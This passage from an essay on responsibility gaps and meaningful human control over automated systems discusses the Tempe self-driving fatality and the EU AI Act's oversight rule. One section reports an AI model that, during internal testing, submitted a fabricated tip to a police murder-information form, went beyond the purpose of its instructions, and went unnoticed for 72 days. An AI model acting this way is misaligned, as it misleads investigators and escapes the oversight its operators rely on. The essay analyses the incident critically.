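His argument makes responsibility depend on too much foresight. The owner of a badly trained dog cannot predict whom it will bite, but we blame him for letting it loose in a playground because it is unpredictable. Knowing that a machine may do something harmful, without knowing what, can be enough to make someone responsible for using it where it can do harm. The gap then shrinks to cases in which people tested the machine properly, used it carefully, and had no good reason to expect the kind of harm that occurred.

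Sven Nyholm gave a different reply in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He argued that a self-driving car should not count as acting alone, because people set its goals, watch over it, and can stop it or change its software. He concluded that we should look for responsibility among these supervisors. This fits a test car with an engineer in it better than a car whose maker updates it from another continent and whose owner knows little about how it works. In the second case, several supervisors may each have a small share of the control.

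In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguish four kinds of responsibility: deserving blame, being able to explain one's conduct to the people it affected, answering to the public as an official or a company does, and taking care beforehand that nothing goes wrong. A company might deserve no blame for a freak accident and still owe the victim's family an explanation. John Danaher (2022) accepts that some responsibility gaps are real and thinks a few may be welcome. If a hospital must choose which of two dying patients gets the last bed, leaving the choice to a machine might spare a doctor from guilt. But the hospital would still have chosen to use the machine, and the family of the patient who died would want to know why.

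### Tracking reasons and tracing to a person

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to state what people must do to control machines in a way that preserves responsibility. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had called for "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what it meant. Having a person press a button is not enough, because someone who presses it whenever a light comes on, without knowing why, controls very little.

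*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* proposes two conditions for meaningful human control. The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system can understand its capabilities and understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

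Tracking resembles Powers's test for control, with a person's reasons in place of the reference value. A householder heats her home to keep the people in it comfortable. If everyone leaves for a week and the thermostat keeps the empty house at 20 degrees, it controls the temperature perfectly but does not track her reason. A controller that detects whether anyone is home tracks her reason better, even though she operates the heater no more directly than before. On this account, a person can control a remote or automatic system, and operating a system directly does not guarantee control over it.

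Both conditions leave problems unresolved. The people involved may have conflicting reasons, as when a passenger wants to arrive sooner and a pedestrian wants the car to slow down. A company could also technically satisfy the tracing condition by naming one employee as responsible for everything. We would then know whom to blame, but not who could have prevented the harm.

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that, without anyone planning it, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

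One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the system had sent the command to close it. The valve had no telltale like those in Wiener's signal tower. Another of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. They stalled the aircraft, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing 228 people. Public accounts of both accidents focused on the operators' and pilots' errors.

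The operators did make errors, and Elish does not deny it. Her evidence comes from a few accidents she studied closely, so it shows how the nearest person can get blamed but not how often that happens.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

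| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software recognised a collision course and began a one-second pause before acting |
| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded, and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

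The car first detected Herzberg from more than 100 metres away, far enough to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it ignored her earlier movements when predicting where she would go next. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the pause to prevent the car from braking hard at false alarms, and they relied on the supervisor to deal with real hazards. The alarm gave the supervisor a fifth of a second to take over, but drivers in the takeover experiments needed about three seconds.

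Only someone already watching the road could have prevented the crash, and Vasquez had been looking down at her phone for much of the trip. The investigators thought an attentive supervisor would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. They named her inattention as the probable cause, but also faulted Uber for assessing the risks poorly and doing too little to keep its supervisors from growing complacent. Uber had recently cut the crew of each test car from two to one, and it rarely checked the recordings that would have shown whether that person was watching the road.

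The system failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved had an overriding reason not to run over a person in the road, but the software did not respond to the fact that Herzberg was a person. It is easier to trace the death to people who could have understood the danger. The engineers knew about the pause, the managers knew that one person would be alone in the car, and Vasquez knew that her job was to watch. Matthias's gap doesn't appear, because nothing the car did depended on an unforeseeable habit it had learned.

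Only Vasquez was prosecuted. In 2019, prosecutors decided there was no basis for charging Uber as a company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. This outcome partly supports Elish's argument. Vasquez was at fault, since she could have put the phone away, but that does not reduce the fault of Uber, which had given a single person the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge said people cannot sustain and then failed to check whether she was doing it.

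### A false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, sent a message through a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. It claimed to remember seeing someone who matched "the description" near a street named on the page, but the page gave no description of a suspect. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the company had set the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

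The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving personal data or sending anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model left the optional name and contact fields blank, and that Anthropic interprets the record to mean the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

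The list of forbidden acts captured its purpose poorly. Whoever wrote it presumably wanted the test to leave the outside world alone, and a made-up tip about a real murder goes against that aim even if it breaks none of the rules, though whether it counts as "destructive" is debatable. By the tracking condition, the model responded to the wording but not to the reason for it. A human tester with the same instructions would probably have seen that the police form was different from a form for ordering a brochure. Clubic's *Anthropic coupe l'accès à Internet de ses IA pendant leurs tests* notes that Anthropic admitted giving its models ambiguous or even impossible instructions in many of the cases it reviewed.

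Tracing is straightforward. Nobody could have predicted this particular message, but anyone who runs a model on random live pages, tells it to carry out tasks and doesn't forbid it to submit forms can expect it to submit some. The test's designers could therefore have foreseen this kind of event, and their employer is responsible for it. No supervisor was at the keyboard to take the blame in their place. If the company had assigned a junior employee to read thousands of test records, that employee might have been in Vasquez's position.

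Anthropic discovered the message on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". When they searched the site's records, they found the message marked as spam. It had never reached an investigator. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the cases the company found as having had "minimal real-world impact". This is true of the tip as far as anyone knows, but not because of the company's supervision. If the message had reached detectives, they could have spent more than two months looking for a witness who did not exist.

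Noticing the problem took up nearly nine-tenths of the delay, so stopping the model faster would have made no difference, just as a faster switch would hardly have helped Wiener's factory owner. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic ended the testing process and added a validation step for future tests. Anthropic has also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations while it checks whether its monitoring can detect such behaviour. This order is sensible because, until someone can see what a machine is doing in time to correct it, limiting what it can reach is safer than trusting its instructions.

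### The European rule on human oversight

The European Union legally requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 of its AI Act requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. The European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that they be able to disregard or reverse the output and to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

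None of these duties apply yet. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them. According to the law firm CMS, they will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027, and the delay was caused by late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into products that have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028.

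Article 14 covers much of what Bainbridge and Wiener worried about. It requires that supervisors understand the system as well as be able to stop it, and it makes the designer responsible for making oversight possible, so a company could not build a car like the one in Tempe and leave the rest to the supervisor. It deals less well with the limits of human supervisors. The doctors in Pakistan had learned about AI's mistakes and still followed many of them, so knowing about automation bias may do little to prevent it. A stop button is also of little use in an aircraft, or wherever else stopping is dangerous, although the article does require the system to halt in a safe state.

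Whether oversight is "effective" is also hard to establish, a problem that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses. An inspector can easily confirm that there is a button, a manual and a trained employee. To find out whether the employee would notice mistakes, the inspector would have to plant some, as Qazi and colleagues did, and count how many the employee missed. The test takes a long time because it has to resemble ordinary work, with mistakes so rare that the employee has stopped expecting them.

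When an AI system identifies someone from a distance by their face or another physical feature, the article also requires at least two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. If each person would miss one false match in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only one in a hundred. But both are looking at the same two photographs and know that the computer has declared a match. If whatever misleads one usually misleads the other, the second check adds very little.
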